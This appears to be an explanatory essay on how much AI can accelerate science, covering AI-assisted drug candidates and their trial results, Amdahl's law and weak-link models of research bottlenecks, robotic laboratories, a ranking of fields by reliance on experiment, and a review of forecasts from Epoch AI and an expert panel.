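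| Treatment | PASI 90, first trial | PASI 90, second trial | PASI 100, first trial | PASI 100, second trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | 61.3% | 51.9% | 33.4% | 25.2% |
| Apremilast, an older pill | 16.8% | 15.9% | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| Placebo | 5% | 4% | 0.7% | 1.1% |

The drug works. The most common side effects Takeda lists are colds, other infections of the nose and throat, and acne. The FDA accepted the company's application in September 2026 and plans to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

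### Does zasocitinib count as "AI-designed"?

BioSpace describes the drug as designed with AI, and Takeda's head of the programme credited AI in an interview with Dermatology Times. The chemists' summary of their discovery paper, reproduced in RCSB PDB's *Crystal structure of the TYK2 pseudokinase domain in complex with TAK-279*, instead credits "computational physics-based predictions". It cites human genetics and clinical results as reasons for choosing TYK2. Chemists supplied many of the ideas that the software scored, and learned the right site from another company's experiments.

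It is therefore fair to call zasocitinib "computer-designed" but misleading to call it "AI-designed", at least if AI means a model that learned from data. For a forecaster, it counts as a success for physics-based calculation on a well-understood target, but it is poor evidence about whether learned models can find new targets.

It is also hard to measure how much the calculations helped. *Probing Allosteric Kinase Modulators as Next Game-Changers in Fighting Neurodegeneration* reports that Bristol Myers Squibb found a starting molecule for the same site by laboratory screening. The company's drug, Sotyktu, won approval in 2022. Zasocitinib will arrive more than four years later, but it seems to be the better drug. In a direct comparison reported in June 2026, it cleared the skin of over 35% of patients, more than 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu. However, a third company, Alumis, has had similarly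 strong results with its own TYK2 pill, so good calculations may not be the only way to get such results.

Schrödinger, a vendor of these methods, claims in its slides that they cut the number of molecules a project has to make from about 5,000 to under 1,000, and the time from 4–6 years to 1.5–3. Nimbus's chief executive, Keiper, says that in its early years the company planned to spend $10 million to get five drug candidates in two years. It took five years and $50 million to get one, though that money also paid for its technology and other projects.

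### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis fills the lungs with scar tissue and typically kills within three or four years. Approved drugs such as nintedanib and pirfenidone slow the decline but do not stop it. Insilico Medicine, a company that develops drugs with AI, used one set of models to look for a new target and another to design a molecule for it.

As Ren and colleagues describe it, the first system combined measurements of diseased lung tissue, maps of how genes interact, and the text of papers, grants and trial records. It filtered candidate targets by novelty and by whether a small molecule could plausibly block them, then ranked the rest, with an enzyme called TNIK first. To test the system, its developers had trained it on data from before a certain date and checked whether it selected targets that drug companies took up later. The date cutoff is a sensible safeguard against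 leaks, but the test measures how well the system predicts which targets companies will pursue, and most of those targets fail.

Ren and colleagues cite earlier studies connecting TNIK to several pathways that drive scarring. In one, a TNIK blocker weakened a scarring-related change in lung cancer cells. The trial's lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, therefore goes too far in saying that TNIK had never been linked to fibrosis. The models' contribution was to pick out TNIK as a target for this disease, since nobody had tried using it that way.

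The second system generated molecules to fit TNIK's known crystal structure. The first good binders hardly dissolved and broke down quickly in liver extracts, which are common problems in drug design. Further rounds of design and testing fixed them. In mice with damaged lungs, the two higher doses of rentosertib reduced the scarred area by more than 75%. Nintedanib did about as well in the same experiment but only slows the disease in patients, so the experiment could not show whether rentosertib would help patients more.

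Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, reported the first trial in patients. It had 71 participants at 22 hospitals in China, divided among three dosing schedules and a placebo. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives the changes after 12 weeks:

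| Group | Patients | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98.4 mL | +10.9 to +185.9 mL |
| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 mL | −116.1 to +75.6 mL |

The difference is 118.7 mL. Combining the two margins of error gives a range of roughly −10 to +250 mL, so the trial doesn't rule out that the drug had no effect. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, a review, calls the 98.4 mL a statistically significant improvement over placebo, but that figure is the change from the patients' own starting point. The top dose also had the best result of the three, and the best result among several small groups tends to exaggerate the real effect.

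Individual measurements were noisy too. One placebo patient's lung capacity differed by more than 600 mL between the screening visit and the start of treatment. An error of that size in one patient shifts the average of a group of 17 by 35 mL. The company rightly also reported the results without this patient. According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, patients need a change of about 80 mL to benefit noticeably. The average gain was above that, but the bottom of its range was far below.

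The trial mainly tested safety, and the safety results were reasonably good. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists occasional liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium. It also describes a separate American trial designed for 60 patients.

The Phase 3 trial should settle whether the drug works. Insilico Medicine (2026) plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and measure how fast their lung capacity declines over 52 weeks. Xu expects approval three to four years after the trial starts, under favourable conditions. Most of that time would go to enrolling and treating patients, which a better algorithm for designing molecules would not speed up. The earlier trial took nine months to enrol 71 patients at 22 hospitals. At the same rate per hospital, 47 centres would need about 19 months to enrol 320, and the last patient would then need a year of treatment.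 It would therefore take about 31 months before anyone could finish the analysis and apply for approval, which is consistent with Xu's estimate.

### A faster approval in China

Some diseases allow much quicker trials. In September 2026 China conditionally approved Mprosevir, a treatment for mild and moderate COVID-19 in adults. Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reports that the drug took three and a half years to get from discovery to the end of its clinical trials.

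The search began in the laboratory, with 49 billion compounds that each carried a DNA tag. Researchers can mix such a collection with a protein and read the tags to identify the compounds that stick. This gave them more than 100 candidates, from which an AI model picked nine to make and test, and six worked well. The model saved the cost of making the other 90 or so. Two other advantages probably saved more time than the model did. Earlier COVID-19 drugs had already shown that the enzyme this drug blocks is a good target, and patients with a mild infection recover or get worse within days, so a trial can show results quickly. Huang Jing, a member of the team, told Liu (2026), in *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市*, that AI has cut costs noticeably but has not yet transformed drug development as a whole.

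### How often drugs pass each phase

The best-known count of AI-derived drugs is *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024), which covers trials up to the end of 2023. The industry group BIO published the usual comparison figures in 2021.

| Stage | All drugs, 2011–2020 | AI-derived drugs | Range compatible with the AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52% | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68% to 97% |
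| Phase 2 | 29% | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12% to 74% |
| Phase 3 | 58% | Too few to count | – |
| Regulator's review | 91% | Too few to count | – |

The advantage in Phase 1 is too large to be luck, but it may not all come from better design. The count included known drugs that AI had matched to new diseases, and doctors often already knew those were safe. BIO also treated every drug that a company stopped developing as a failure, even if the company stopped for financial reasons. In Phase 2, the AI-derived drugs may or may not have done better than usual. In July 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) similarly described few drugs, more success in Phase 1, and an advantage that might not last.

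This pattern makes sense because models are good at designing molecules that dissolve, last in the body and avoid the wrong proteins, and Phase 1 mostly tests for such things. Phase 2 tests whether the biological idea behind the drug is right. BenevolentAI's eczema drug BEN-2293 was safe in a 2023 trial but didn't relieve itching or inflammation. Recursion dropped REC-994, for a disease of the brain's blood vessels, in 2025 after early signs of benefit had faded. Verge Genomics' VRG50635, for the nerve disease ALS, never got beyond an early trial. However, BenevolentAI used its software to predict in February 2020 that the arthritis drug baricitinib might help against COVID-19, and large trials confirmed it. Baricitinib was already on the market, so it could skip most of the usual development steps.

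Multiplying the success rates for ordinary drugs at the four stages gives 7.9%, or about one approval for every 13 drugs that enter trials. If AI-derived drugs kept their 88% success rate in Phase 1 and then matched ordinary drugs in later stages, 13% would win approval. If they also kept their 40% rate in Phase 2, 18% would win approval, more than double the rate for ordinary drugs, but this estimate rests on four Phase 2 successes.

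### Eroom's law

The cost of developing a new drug, after inflation, has roughly doubled every nine years, or risen about 8% a year, according to Tomašev and colleagues. Jack Scannell and colleagues reported this trend in 2012 and called it Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards, because it is the opposite of Moore's law, under which computing power keeps getting cheaper. One widely cited estimate puts the cost at $2.6 billion per drug, including failures and the return investors could have earned elsewhere.

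Costs rose while the tools improved. Scannell's team noted that a chemist in the 1990s could make hundreds of times as many molecules as one in the early 1980s, and that DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. So better tools for the early steps do not guarantee cheaper medicines. One reason is that each new drug has to compete with the good drugs that already exist. Zasocitinib would have looked like a breakthrough in 1990, but in 2027 it will compete with Sotyktu and with Icotyde, a Johnson & Johnson pill that has also beaten Sotyktu in a trial.

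The law is only an observed trend. In 2020 Michael Ringel and colleagues found that the number of new drugs per dollar had stopped falling around 2010 and had risen a little since, partly because companies had better evidence, such as human genetics, for choosing drug targets.

As a rough calculation, suppose each candidate costs $20 million to design and prepare for trials, then $15 million in Phase 1, $40 million in Phase 2 and $150 million in Phase 3. With BIO's success rates, one approved drug costs about $1 billion, most of it spent on drugs that fail. If design and preparation became free, the cost would fall to about $740 million, but costs rising at Eroom's rate would cancel that saving in about four years. If models also raised the Phase 2 success rate from 29% to 50%, the cost would fall to $550 million. Funders should therefore value tools that choose better targets at least as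 highly as tools that design molecules faster.

Faster design could even make trials harder to run. Tomašev and colleagues point out that volunteers are scarce, and that treatments tailored to small groups of patients would divide them further. A company that needs 320 people with a rare form of a disease may take years to find them.

Regulators can save time by dropping trials that would add little. A Petrie-Flom Center paper, co-written by a developer of biological drugs, gives the example of biosimilars, near copies of existing biological medicines. If laboratory tests show that the copy matches the original closely enough, a new trial of whether it works may be unnecessary, because trials have already tested the original in patients. The new product stays close to the evidence, like a simulated screw between two tested sizes. A drug that targets an Alzheimer's mechanism nobody has tried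 targeting in people has no such evidence, so it would still need a full trial.

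## Work out how much experiment limits a field

Drug trials are slow for several reasons, most of which also apply outside medicine. The main cause of delay differs by field, and so do the remedies. Tomašev and colleagues discuss many of the causes in their paper on how AI agents could share scarce laboratories.

### Why experiments take so long

Some experiments have to wait for organisms to grow or age. Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and that some experiments give no useful result until the mice are old. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a crop bred to survive drought, which researchers have to grow in several climates for at least one season. Breeders can grow up to six generations of spring wheat a year under lamps that stay on for 22 hours a day, but that doesn't show how the wheat would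 cope with a dry summer in a field.

Other experiments are limited by access to a scarce facility. In 2024 astronomers asked for about nine times as many hours on the James Webb Space Telescope as were available. If AI doubled the number of good proposals, the telescope would still have the same number of observing hours. Particle physicists have the same problem with accelerators, which take years to build.

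Noise forces researchers to repeat themselves. Suppose individual measurements vary with a standard deviation of σ, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups. Each group then needs roughly

n = 16 × (σ/d)²

measurements. If σ is twice as large as d, that is 64 per group. Halving the noise would cut it to 16, so a steadier instrument can save more work than a faster one.

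Ethics and consent rule out some experiments and delay others. A software company can show two versions of a page to a million users without asking them. Doctors may assign patients to treatments at random only if the patients agree and experts are unsure which treatment is better. Ethics boards often take months to approve a study. Climate experiments are further limited because researchers have only one planet and could not compare it with an untreated one or start again after a mistake.

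Hospital records might seem to offer a way round all this, because they already describe millions of treatments. The trouble is that doctors chose who got which treatment. Here are some invented records for 1,000 patients:

| Patients who recovered | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All cases | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

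The treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 points in both severity groups, but it looks harmful overall because doctors gave it mostly to the sickest patients. An analyst can correct for this if the records include severity, but otherwise no computation on those records can reveal the treatment's true effect. In a trial that assigned treatment at random, the treated and untreated patients would be about equally sick, and their recovery rates would be about 70% with treatment and 60% without.

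Tomašev and colleagues therefore want AI systems to use old records to discard weak ideas, and experiments to establish causes. But old records can sometimes help establish causes too. For example, people inherit gene variants more or less at random, so a variant that weakens a protein can serve as a rough natural trial of a drug that blocks that protein.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can use them. The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share f of the work S times faster. That share now takes f/S, and the rest still takes 1 − f. The new total is 1 − f + f/S, so

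speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

However large S becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − f).

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy guesses that f is about 0.9 in pure mathematics and 0.3 in commercial aviation, where companies still have to build prototypes, test them and satisfy regulators. The last row of the table shows a 12-year project with 3 years of design, so f is 0.25.

| Field or project | f | Speed-up if S = 10 | If S = 100 | If the work becomes instant |
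|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Commercial aviation | 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 12-year project | 0.25 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Instant design would cut the 12-year project to 9 years. A tenfold speed-up of the design would already cut it to 9.3 years, so a still better model could save at most another 0.3 years. A forecaster should therefore put more effort into estimating f than S.

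One way to estimate f is to go through the calendars of a few finished projects, counting only the work that held up the project. If a student wrote the paper's introduction while the mice were ageing, a model that writes introductions instantly would not have shortened the project.

Duraisamy published his guesses in November 2025 and presents them as a simplification. By one measure, mathematics has since exceeded the limit he estimated, because the most-mentioned open problems are now being solved at about 16 times the rate of the best year before 2026. AI probably took over more than 90% of the work of finding a proof. Companies also run thousands of agents on different problems at once, and Amdahl's law only limits how quickly each project can finish.

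### Fewer, cheaper and parallel tests

The law also treats the amount of testing as fixed, but better predictions can reduce it. Suppose a chemist looks for a catalyst by trying one candidate at a time, with a week to design each one and three weeks to make and test it. If each has a 10% chance of working, the chemist needs ten tries on average. If better predictions raise that chance to 20%, the average falls to five.

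| Average time to find a catalyst | 10% succeed | 20% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Design takes a week | 40 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Design is instant | 30 weeks | 15 weeks |

When design is a quarter of the work, as in the 12-year project, making it instant speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 1.33. Doubling the success rate speeds it up by a factor of 2 without making any step faster, and the two together give a factor of 2.67. The pessimists' argument leaves out the success rate, which is a serious gap because gains of this size do happen. The network that found halicin raised the hit rate about tenfold, though a hit meant only that a compound killed bacteria in a dish.

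A team that tests its candidates side by side needs 29 of them for a 95% chance of at least one success if the success rate is 10%, and 14 if it is 20%. Predictions that double the success rate in this way cut the cost of testing by about half, but the successful candidate still takes just as long to test.

Testing in parallel saves time only if the tests don't depend on each other. A laboratory with enough benches can finish a thousand separate week-long tests in a week. But if each of ten such tests depends on the result of the one before, they take ten weeks however many benches there are.

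Old data can sometimes replace a new experiment, or at least suggest a good one. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, recalls how Don Swanson connected two separate sets of papers in 1986. One set dealt with fish oil and the thickness of blood, the other with blood and Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers lose circulation in the cold. Nobody had published a link between fish oil and the syndrome. Swanson suggested one without using a laboratory, but doctors still needed a trial to find out whether fish oil helped.

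Much of the useful data is secret. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an AI system trained on public papers may propose experiments that a company has already tried and abandoned. They suggest a market where laboratories could sell access to their results, including failures, priced by how much uncertainty the data would remove. Buyers would probably struggle to judge that in advance, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge.

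New instruments can cut the cost of a test enormously. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. The cost fell roughly 180,000-fold, whereas halving every two years would have cut it about 1,400-fold. A forecaster in 2001 who treated the cost of sequencing as fixed would have been badly wrong about genetics but about right about medicines, where Eroom's law held for about another decade.

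### Amodei's limits on intelligence

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei lists five things that would hold science back even if millions of AI models were each smarter than a Nobel laureate. The first is the speed of the outside world, since an experimenter's intelligence doesn't make cells grow faster. Second, data may be missing, as in particle physics. Third, some systems are chaotic, and even a vastly better computer could predict them only slightly further ahead. Fourth, people impose laws and habits that a well-behaved AI would respect. Fifth, nothing can break the laws of physics.

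Amodei nevertheless expects such AI to produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. If the experiments stayed the same, a tenfold speed-up would require f to be at least 0.9 by Amdahl's law. Blekhman supposes that reading papers and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, so making them a hundred times faster would save less than 5% of the time. The two disagree mainly about what AI will do. Blekhman describes tools that read papers and suggest hypotheses, while Amodei describes a virtual biologist that also directs experiments and invents new methods.

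The new methods matter most to Amodei's case. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as gene editing, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks talented people could have made many of these discoveries earlier, and that most don't depend on each other, so AI could pursue them in parallel. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them to learn what they can't deduce.

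His main example is CRISPR, which bacteria use to fight viruses. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. This is weaker evidence for the value of intelligence than it seems. In the 1980s they had seen only a puzzling pattern of repeated DNA. They needed many more virus sequences than anyone had then to connect it with viruses, and further experiments to learn how the system finds and cuts its target. A genius could have shortened the 25 years, but biologists spent some of that time collecting data.

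Amodei has a stronger argument about clinical trials, which he says are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. A trial needs about 1,560 patients per group to detect a rise in the recovery rate from 50% to 55%, but only about 40 to detect a rise to 80%. Much smaller trials could therefore show that better drugs work, although detecting rare harms would still require large trials.

*Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that even Amodei is too cautious, because nobody can be confident that most of these limits are unavoidable. Amodei partly agrees, and expects AI to find substitutes for some slow experiments, such as cell tests that better predict what happens in people. That is plausible in the long run, but someone has to compare each substitute with real patients before relying on it, just as engineers pulled out 90 real screws before the FDA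 accepted a simulated test.

### Weak links

Economists have built similar limits into models of research, where a project is a series of tasks and the least productive task matters most. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) combines the productivity of the tasks in a harmonic mean, the kind of average implicit in Amdahl's law. If two equally important tasks both have a productivity of 1, their harmonic mean is 1. If one becomes infinitely productive, the mean rises only to 2, because the other task still takes as long as before.

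The model differs from Amdahl's law in one useful way: a laboratory can spend the money it saves on the tasks that remain. If tasks that took up a share s of spending become infinitely productive,

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s)²

About a third of research spending goes on things other than people. If all the machines that money pays for became infinitely good, progress would be 2.25 times as fast, compared with 1.5 times under Amdahl's law. If AI could do only half of what those machines do, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

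Taking over people's work has a much larger effect:

| Share of human research tasks automated | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

These maximums assume that every machine in the laboratory, including the microscopes and accelerators, becomes infinitely productive, so real gains would be smaller. Even so, automating more kinds of task would help more than improving AI at the tasks it already does, because a tenfold speed-up is impossible in this model until machines do a little over half of what researchers now do.

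Jones bases his choice of average on a study that estimated how strongly weak members hold back research teams in hundreds of fields. Machines may not follow the same pattern. He also measures progress per dollar, so his formula overestimates progress in fields where more spending can't speed up the work. A laboratory can use the money it saves on data analysis to hire more technicians, but it can't make a mouse age faster. Amdahl's lower figure is the better guide for those fields.

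*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) applies the idea of weak links to the whole economy. It argues that large gains will arrive late, because AI first has to take over the vast majority of the weak links, and people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) reports results that Jones and Christopher Tonetti calculated with such a model. In their results, automation puts output only 4% above its usual path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. These figures are for output in general, so they are weak evidence about any one science.

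Agrawal and colleagues' own model gives more reason for hope. It divides research into four stages (finding a question, having an idea, designing something to test, and testing it) and multiplies their productivities. Doubling the quality of the designs then doubles the output even if testing gets no faster, as it did for the chemist with the catalysts. This model suits a field where most of the effort is wasted on bad candidates, but if even a good candidate takes years to test, it is better to add up times, as Amdahl did.

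### What robotic laboratories have achieved

Using robots to run experiments addresses the bottleneck directly. King defines a self-driving laboratory as one that chooses experiments, carries them out, and analyses the results within a limited field. King helped build two early examples: Adam, which studied yeast genes, and Eve, which searched for drugs.

The largest recent demonstration ran for six months and ended with a report in February 2026. OpenAI connected GPT‑5 to a robotic laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to make a protein cheaply in a mixture of ingredients taken from cells, without any living cells. GPT‑5 chose the mixtures, and the robots combined them in tiny wells, kept them warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured how brightly the protein glowed. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and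 titer* that the system tested about 36,000 mixtures, or roughly 200 a day, compared with the A-Lab's 21 or so recipes a day. The cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous best of $698.

It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT‑5. The $698 figure is from another group's paper, not a side-by-side test. Halfway through, people improved the DNA and the cell extract, and gave GPT‑5 web access and the other group's paper. Performance then jumped, but nobody can separate the effects of these changes because they were made together. The mixtures may also suit some proteins better than others. When the team tried one of the best on 12 other proteins, only six were plentiful enough to see with a standard test.

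The experiment is better evidence about the bottleneck. Run one after another, 36,000 incubations of 20 hours each would take 82 years, so the search was possible only because many ran in parallel. GPT‑5 learned from the results in six rounds, which took six months. If all the mixtures in each round had incubated together, the total incubation time would have been five days. Machines, supplies and preparation evidently took up most of the remaining time, and when the laboratory was busy, some mixtures sat for up to 30 hours. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, wants the process under study to be the only limit on the pace of discovery. By that standard, Ginkgo's robots still have plenty of room to improve.

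Noise was a problem too. At first, results from identical mixtures varied by more than 40%. GPT‑5's notes mentioned this, and people changed some of the stock solutions, which cut the typical variation to 17%. By the formula above, detecting a 10% difference between two mixtures takes 256 repeats of each when the variation is 40%, and 46 when it is 17%. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that people had to handle the ingredients and improve the procedure.

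Robots also change what an experiment costs. Smith and colleagues report that ingredients and disposable parts, not staff, account for most of the expense in a robotic laboratory. Cheaper chemicals or fewer tests would therefore save more than cheaper robots.

Faster reactions let a lab learn from more experiments in the same time. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, in *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية* (2026), describes PoLARIS, a system from North Carolina State University and Brown University that makes light-emitting crystals in small moving droplets. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, one every six minutes, and used the results to adjust the recipe as it went. A biologist whose cells take a day to respond would need four months to run 120 experiments one after another.

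Even a robotic laboratory can generate far more hypotheses than it can test. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast, involving 16 amino acids. The researchers selected hypotheses about five of the amino acids for testing, and people still did some of the physical work. Robots also break down. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that operate around the clock with help from students at home.

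Setting up a new kind of experiment is another delay, because most robotic laboratories can run only the procedures that engineers built them for. Aspuru-Guzik (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, presents a system that plans the layout, simulates it and trains the robots in the skills they need. The system has carried out a real synthesis of quantum dots, tiny crystals that emit light. If such systems work for many kinds of experiment, they could save more time than faster robots would.

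Quick measurements could help too. Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, propose that an AI agent estimate a metal's strength from a quick hardness test and order the slower test only when the estimate is uncertain. They warn that a hardness test can miss hidden pores that would make the metal break, and they have yet to test the whole system. They also cite a 2025 study in which language-model agents kept choosing the same experiments after researchers replaced the real results with shuffled ones, so faster robots would not have improved the agents' choices.

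Robots can't make a patient's disease progress faster or give consent on a patient's behalf, but some of the delay before an experiment is easier to remove. Blekhman describes a company called Capable that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours, though an experiment that short can only detect effects that appear within a day. It reached that speed largely by building its own animal facility, getting its procedures approved in advance, and keeping vets on standby.

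Instant design would cut the 12-year project to its nine years of testing. If two of those years were laboratory work and robots did it ten times faster, the project would take 7.2 years. Blekhman also notes that a grant typically takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. If the project could not start until then, a funder who decided in four weeks would save another 11 to 17 months.

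## Rank the fields and compare the forecasts

The table ranks fields by the share of their computed results that people can trust without a physical test, from most to hardly any. The order is a judgement, and an asterisk marks the placings that people have good reason to dispute. Theoretical physics has two rows because checking what a law implies is much easier than finding out whether it holds in nature.

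| Field | Can people check results without experiment? | Are the equations known and solvable? | Is there enough data? | Time and cost of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Yes | Axioms take their place | Rarely matters | Hours to days of computing for a formal proof |
| 2. Theoretical physics: calculations | Yes | Usually | Rarely matters | Minutes to weeks, mostly of people's time |
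| 3. Machine learning* | No, but the experiments run on computers | No | Yes | Hours for a small model, weeks on thousands of chips for a large one |
| 4. Quantum chemistry | Partly | Yes for small molecules | Yes for common ones | Days to months |
| 5. Weather | No | Known, solved roughly | Yes | Days, at almost no extra cost |
| 6. Structural biology | No | Known, not solvable | Yes for shapes, no for motion and binding | Months to years, about $100,000 per structure |
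| 7. Social science* | No | No | Yes for survey answers, less for behaviour | Days for a survey, years for some field trials |
| 8. Materials* | No | Known, solved roughly | Few records of failures | Days to make a powder, years to make a product |
| 9. Cell biology* | No | No | Not yet | Weeks to months |
| 10. Clinical medicine | No | No | Many records, few that establish causes | Up to ten years, about $2.6 billion per approved drug including failures |
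| 11. Theoretical physics: new laws* | No | The equations are what is in doubt | No | Often decades, on instruments that can cost billions |

Mathematics comes first because a proof assistant such as Lean can settle whether a proof is correct. Physics is second because its calculations are nearly as easy to check, though physicists rarely write them in a form that Lean can read. Machine learning is third because its experiments need chips but no laboratory. Its rank is debatable, since models did badly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method, but METR found that AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic a great deal.

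Quantum chemists can estimate the error in a calculation on a small molecule before anyone measures it. Copper oxides would rank far lower if the table listed them separately. Nobody can check a weather forecast in advance, but forecasters can compare it with the actual weather within days, so developers quickly learn where their models go wrong. Structural biologists wait much longer for a test, although they can use AlphaFold's confidence scores to see which parts of a prediction to doubt.

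Social science could rank higher or lower, because language models predict the average effects of messages in surveys well but did much worse on large studies that included field experiments. Materials science would rank above structural biology if calculating that a crystal is stable counted as a success. It ranks lower here because disorder invalidates many of those predictions and a stable crystal may have no use.

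Cell biology is near the bottom because adding up the effects of single genes still predicts their combined effect about as well as the best models do. In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, Albergotti (2026) expects robots that can handle mice and slice tissue to keep laboratories running around the clock, which would make experiments much cheaper. That could end the shortage of data and move the field up several places. But most of those robots don't exist yet, and no one could train a model to replace the experiments until biologists had run them.

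In clinical medicine, tests are slow and nobody knows the right target for many diseases, so drug companies crowd around the targets they trust. According to Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*, the investor Bruce Booth counts more than 100 drug programmes worldwide for each of the eight most popular targets, and he expects AI to make the crowding worse. New laws of physics rank last because their tests, unlike drug trials, may not finish within a few years. Richard Dawid would probably rank them higher, since he thinks scientists can justifiably place some trust in a theory before testing it.

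### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

Epoch AI published *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, in September 2025. Epoch assumed that developers would keep increasing computing power at the recent rate, so that the largest models of 2030 would take about 1,000 times as much computing to train as those of 2025. It also extended the trends in benchmark scores. It expected that by 2030 AI would write complex scientific software from a plain description, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, and answer difficult questions about laboratory procedures.

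Epoch AI's summary *What will AI look like in 2030?* estimates that such assistants would eventually make scientists 10–20% more productive at the tasks they help with. Epoch based this range on studies of programmers. Six of the seven studies it found reported gains of 20–70%, and the seventh, arguably the most careful, found a 20% slowdown. Epoch expected few if any drugs approved by 2030 to have benefited from the AI tools of 2025, because those drugs were already in development.

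The mathematics forecast was far too low. Epoch had named proving a substantial new theorem as a task on which AI was not yet showing much improvement, but fourteen months later Claude and Levent Alpöge had completed a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Epoch had called its forecast a minimum and warned that breakthroughs in such areas are hard to predict, so the forecast wasn't strictly wrong. Still, it would have badly misled a mathematician who used it to plan the next five years.

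The forecast for drugs still looks sound. A model helped to choose Mprosevir, the COVID-19 drug that China approved in September 2026, but the drug's developers must have used that model before the trials began, so the approval doesn't show what the tools of 2025 can do. Another drug for a fast-moving infection could prove Epoch wrong before 2030. Epoch also mentions products like mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can update each year without repeating the full approval process.

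Nobody has measured the 10–20% gain across the sciences. The 30% rise in high-energy theory preprints comes closest to a test, but the number of papers is a poor measure of how much useful work a physicist does in an hour. Epoch's broadest claim, that digital research would advance proportionally more than physical research, has held up very well so far.

### The expert panel

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts from computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the results of its survey on science, which 277 experts answered in August and September 2025. Their median forecasts were:

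| Question | By or in 2027 | By or in 2030 | By or in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs | 1.6% | 5% | 25% |

The experts disagreed widely about the Millennium problems. For 2040, a quarter of them gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. Many optimists cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and its partners were close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. Pessimists pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. They also argued that the rest needed new concepts, which language models could not supply.

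OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than a year after the survey. Hassabis had predicted the date almost correctly, though the proof came from a rival company. The pessimists' argument about new concepts failed, at least for Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis.

The panel's question is still officially open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says so. Clay's rules require a published solution, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that Clay's president said it had not yet decided whether to award the prize for the Riemann hypothesis. The answer for 2027 will therefore almost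 certainly be no, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026.

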